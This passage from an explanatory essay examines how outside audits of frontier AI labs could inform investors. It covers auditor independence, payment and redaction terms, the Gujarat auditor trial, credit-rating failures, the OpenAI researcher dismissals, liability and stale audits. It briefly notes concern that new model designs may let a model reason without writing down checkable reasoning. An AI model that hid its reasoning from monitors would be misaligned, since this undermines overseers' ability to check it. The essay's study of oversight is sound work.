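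| Unsound labs that pass | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Chance that a lab is sound if it passes | 76/82, about 93% | 76/90, about 84% |
| Chance that a lab is unsound if it fails | 14/18, about 78% | 6/10, or 60% |

Before the audit, an investor gives a lab an 80% chance of being sound. A pass from the strict auditor raises that to about 93% and cuts the chance that the lab is unsound by almost two-thirds. A pass from the lax auditor raises it only to about 84%.

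A fail from the lax auditor is also weaker evidence than a fail from the strict one. The lax auditor fails just as many sound labs by mistake but catches far fewer unsound ones, so mistakes make up a larger share of its fails.

Suppose an investor is considering a stake worth $10 billion if the lab is sound and $6 billion if it isn't. With no audit, the stake is worth $9.2 billion on average. It is worth about $9.7 billion if the lab passes a strict audit and about $9.4 billion if it passes a lax one. A strict pass therefore justifies paying roughly $500 million more, while a lax pass justifies less than $200 million more. If the investor thought the two kinds of auditor equally likely and couldn't tell which one the lab had hired, a passing lab would have about an 88% chance of being sound.

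A stake in a lab that failed its audit would be worth about $6.9 billion after the strict audit and $7.6 billion after the lax one. A large private investor could demand a lower price, walk away, or hold back part of the money until the lab had fixed the problem and passed a second audit. The investor should ask for the exceptions first, because a fail over missing paperwork calls for a different response from a fail over a model that can help make a weapon.

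Public shareholders have fewer choices. Once a listed lab announces that it has failed, its share price will probably fall before most shareholders can sell. They can use a pass or fail mainly to decide whether to buy, and someone whose pension is in an index fund doesn't choose which shares the fund buys.

Investors don't know what share of unsound labs an auditor would pass, because there have been too few audits of AI companies. One way to find out is to give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat the work, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a check on audit quality. If the second auditor found a broken test that the first had missed, investors would have a reason to trust the first one less. Agreement between them would be somewhat reassuring, although both could have missed the same thing.

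## Who pays the auditor and who decides what it may say

A lab with poor safety practices is far more likely to pass a lax audit than a strict one, so it has a good reason to choose a lax auditor if it can. Ordinary contract terms can also weaken an audit without any bribery or faked logs, and some of these terms appear in the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with outside evaluators in late 2026.

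### How a lab can weaken an audit without lying

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a lab could also use them to keep out an expert it dislikes.

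An independent body could assign the auditors instead, and it might well not have picked Goodfire. OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to advice than to an audit.

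The lab usually pays the auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce takes no fee for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. A nonprofit can afford to do that once or twice, but it probably can't do large yearly audits of several labs without being paid.

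With pooled payment, every lab would pay into a common fund that would pay the auditors. US accounting has a partial version of this. Listed companies pay a levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit them, but each company still pays its own auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that a lab can't shop around for the auditor that asks for the least.

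A lab can also set a narrow scope. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than that survey. The first phase covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which investors would presumably want to know first.

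A lab's control over an auditor's future access may be the subtlest of these powers. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they hadn't settled the details when they announced it. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report while it is still negotiating the next assessment. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from a lab and expects to keep it as a client for four more years risks losing $4 million in fees if it reports something bad. If a second auditor had a 20% chance of catching a dishonest report, the penalty for dishonesty would have to exceed $20 million before honesty paid better. Plenty of auditors would be honest anyway, but a five-year contract that the lab couldn't cancel would remove most of the temptation to hide bad findings until the final year.

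### Who controls the published text

Trade secrets matter most when the auditor wants to publish. According to NDTV, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But the same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and necessary for judging a model's risks.

OpenAI's agreements let it ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, which covers nearly everything an auditor sees inside a lab. Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, add a useful limit: OpenAI can't request a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Transluce accepted a tighter restriction and can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

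Anthropic gave METR better terms. NDTV reports that the company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

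Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. An investor who hears that a lab has "independent evaluators" should ask which tier those evaluators are in.

The easiest remedy is to give auditors the right to say publicly when a lab has refused them access. Saying that an auditor asked for the training logs and didn't get them seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of Apollo's own agreement.

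An auditor also needs somewhere to send findings it can't publish. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there directly. That helps if the directors are willing to overrule the executives. If they aren't, it would be better to send the findings to a regulator, though neither the agreements nor the White House accord creates one.

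The board could also hear from the lab's own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent team of employees who check the company's controls and report to the directors rather than to management. Such a team could read secrets that a lab would never show an outsider. But its members would work for the lab, so investors would have more reason to doubt them.

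### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from polluting factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many factories to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

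Their two-year trial covered 473 plants. They randomly selected about half for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. In the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

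Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives mattered and not just the auditors' characters. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varies between plants). This modest average reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

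The researchers introduced random assignment, the pooled fee and the repeat measurements together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A lab that adopted only pooled payment couldn't assume it would get the same result.

### What the trial suggests for AI labs

An AI auditor whose client can replace it has the same reason to be lenient, though the size of the effect may be very different. Chimney smoke has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a second engineer can show that the first one lied. AI auditors have no such limit against which to check a claim of "rigorous safety testing". A second auditor can still recheck the parts of an audit that have a right answer, such as how many test questions a model received or whether a former employee can still open the model's files.

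Random assignment also works less well with so few labs. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could measure smoke about equally well. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier labs and a few teams that can audit them, and those teams have different skills. An independent body could still choose among the qualified teams, and that might be good enough, because the main purpose is to stop labs from choosing their own auditors. Labs would no doubt try to influence that body, and if they funded it voluntarily, they could threaten to stop.

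The fall in pollution may be harder to reproduce. The state's pollution regulator could fine a factory or shut it down, so honest reports put the worst polluters at risk. An honest report on an AI lab might only annoy some of its investors. If investors are still eager to buy its shares, the lab has little reason to change.

### What went wrong with credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for these grades, but since the 1970s the borrowers have usually paid. Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, four years before its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P). *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared both agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P started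 charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

The consequences were much worse in the housing bubble of the 2000s. A small number of banks created complicated securities out of home loans and could take their business elsewhere if a rating agency was too strict. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Payment doesn't fully explain the failed ratings, because flawed models and bad data also contributed.

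Frontier AI resembles the mortgage market more than the ordinary bond market, because an auditor with only five possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. Buyers in both the AI and mortgage markets also rely on a grade because they can't inspect the product themselves.

In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board, rather than the banks, choose the credit rating agencies for the riskiest kinds of securities. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. AI labs could probably resist a similar plan for auditors too, since they have a lot of money and only need to keep things as they are.

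### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

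OpenAI says all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes, the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It also told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

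The researchers call this a pretext and allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* compares the reasons they say the company gave them. Korbak was told it was about how he communicated with METR, though he says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that she reported her mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

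On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI then investigated the leak and asked three researchers, whom it later dismissed, to unlock their personal phones. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, whom METR had hired to help with its review. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

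The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled or what evidence it has. Different reasons for three people don't show the reasons were false, since three people can break different rules. It looks bad to dismiss the main contact for an outside investigation a few weeks after the investigation embarrassed the company. But a company that really found an employee sending its model designs to outsiders through an unapproved app would probably dismiss that employee too, and would have a privacy reason not to publish the details.

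The researchers probably don't qualify as legally protected whistleblowers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who says California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties. If he is right, an engineer who reports a problem to an outside auditor without permission has less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general.

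The three also published a letter urging OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. They wrote that their contacts outside the company had been "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

In September, Sam Altman offered "employee-like access". The November announcement partly kept that promise, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships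 to deepen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which promised much less than Altman did.

### What staff may tell an auditor

Auditors interview staff partly to find out whether the official account is true. In the earlier example, a biological weapons test skipped half its questions. An engineer notices the bug and knows that an auditor is working down the corridor. She has signed a confidentiality agreement and has heard that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, but nobody has told her exactly what they did wrong. Her safest choice is to say nothing. The auditor may then honestly sign a wrong conclusion, although nobody has falsified a document.

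OpenAI's current terms don't remove this problem. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake is unlikely to do so if the company will hear about it first. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees but can't read the company's internal Slack messages.

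Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, but OpenAI still has a lot of influence over findings that rest only on what employees say.

Korbak told Hindustan Times that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for every dismissal, because employees can't avoid a mistake that the company won't describe. He wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. The rules could list forbidden topics, name an approved app, and promise that nobody will lose their job for answering an auditor's question in good faith. METR has proposed that developers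 also allow private interviews with staff.

Anthropic has already told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories. One of those categories is model architecture, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. Architecture is valuable to rivals, but the dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about it because some new designs may let a model think for longer without writing down reasoning that people can check. Even a clear list can therefore exclude something important for safety. Anthropic could at least let METR ask whether a new design makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, and publish the answer without revealing the design.

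### State rules for AI auditors

State legislators have proposed several ways to regulate AI auditors. California's AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out AI audits mandated by state law, beginning in January 2027. The agency would publish information about the auditors and let people report misconduct. This would make it easier to find out who an auditor is, though enrolling is much easier than passing an examination.

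AB 1405 would require the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. Investors would see the auditor's entry in the register but have no right to the findings. The bill also wouldn't make any lab commission an audit, since it relies on other laws to do that.

California's SB 813 would give labs a reason to have their models certified voluntarily. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, taking into account their independence from the industry. Developers of certified models would get a legal defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Investors would probably value that defence as well as the certificate. But if labs could choose among several certifiers, those certifiers might compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Investors would also learn little from the certificate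 beyond the fact that the model had passed.

Illinois's SB 315 is more directly relevant to investors because it deals with outside audits of frontier developers. Its value to them depends largely on who receives the auditor's report. If the full version goes only to the company or to state officials, and the company can black out trade secrets in the public version, shareholders would be in much the same position as under California's SB 53. They would know an audit had happened, which is useful, but they might not learn what exceptions the auditor found. A state could fix this fairly easily by requiring a public summary that lists the exceptions and any access the company refused.

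### Who pays if the auditor is wrong

The risk of being sued gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but under California law investors may find it hard to sue over a careless report. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), people who had invested in Osborne Computer sued the accounting firm that had approved the company's accounts before it went bankrupt. The California Supreme Court held that a careless auditor is generally liable for negligence only to its client. An auditor can also be liable to people it knew its report was meant to influence, and auditors who commit fraud have much wider liability.

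Investors in a private round could therefore ask the auditor to name them in its contract as intended readers. Public shareholders may have another way to hold the auditor liable. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, an expert who agrees to have its report cited in a prospectus is liable for that part. An AI auditor could avoid this liability by refusing consent.

In 2010, Congress removed a rule that had protected rating agencies from Section 11 liability, and the agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings in prospectuses. Sales of some securities stalled because the rules required a rating, and the SEC quickly told companies they could leave the ratings out. Making AI auditors fully liable might likewise leave no one willing to do the audits.

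An investor who loses $4 billion on a lab after a bad audit might try to recover it from an auditor that earned $1 million. No small nonprofit could pay that much, and few insurers would want to cover the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, while ensuring that someone is still responsible. Capping damages at, say, 20 times the fee could also work. The cap wouldn't compensate the investors, but the risk of losing $20 million would be enough to make an auditor check the logs.

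### Audits of last season's model

An audit can also mislead investors if the lab has released a newer model since. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about three of them. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is longer than that interval, so some of its findings may concern an old model by the time anyone reads them.

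Some parts of an audit go out of date faster than others. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around its safeguards and labs change its design. Access controls and monitoring change more slowly, and the rules on who can stop a release change least often. An auditor might therefore need to check those rules only once a year, while testing each important model before its release. This is cheaper than repeating the whole audit every 110 days, but the tests that need repeating most often are also the most expensive and the most likely to delay a launch.

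A lab could exploit the delay by scheduling the audit just before it replaces a well-behaved model, then advertising the pass while selling the new one. The auditor should therefore be free to say publicly that a pass no longer applies. US accounting standards have a rule for a related problem. If an auditor learns after signing that the accounts were wrong, and the company won't tell the people who rely on them, the auditor must warn regulators and any investors it knows are relying on its report. An AI auditor would need a contractual right to give such warnings, because otherwise the lab could claim they were confidential.
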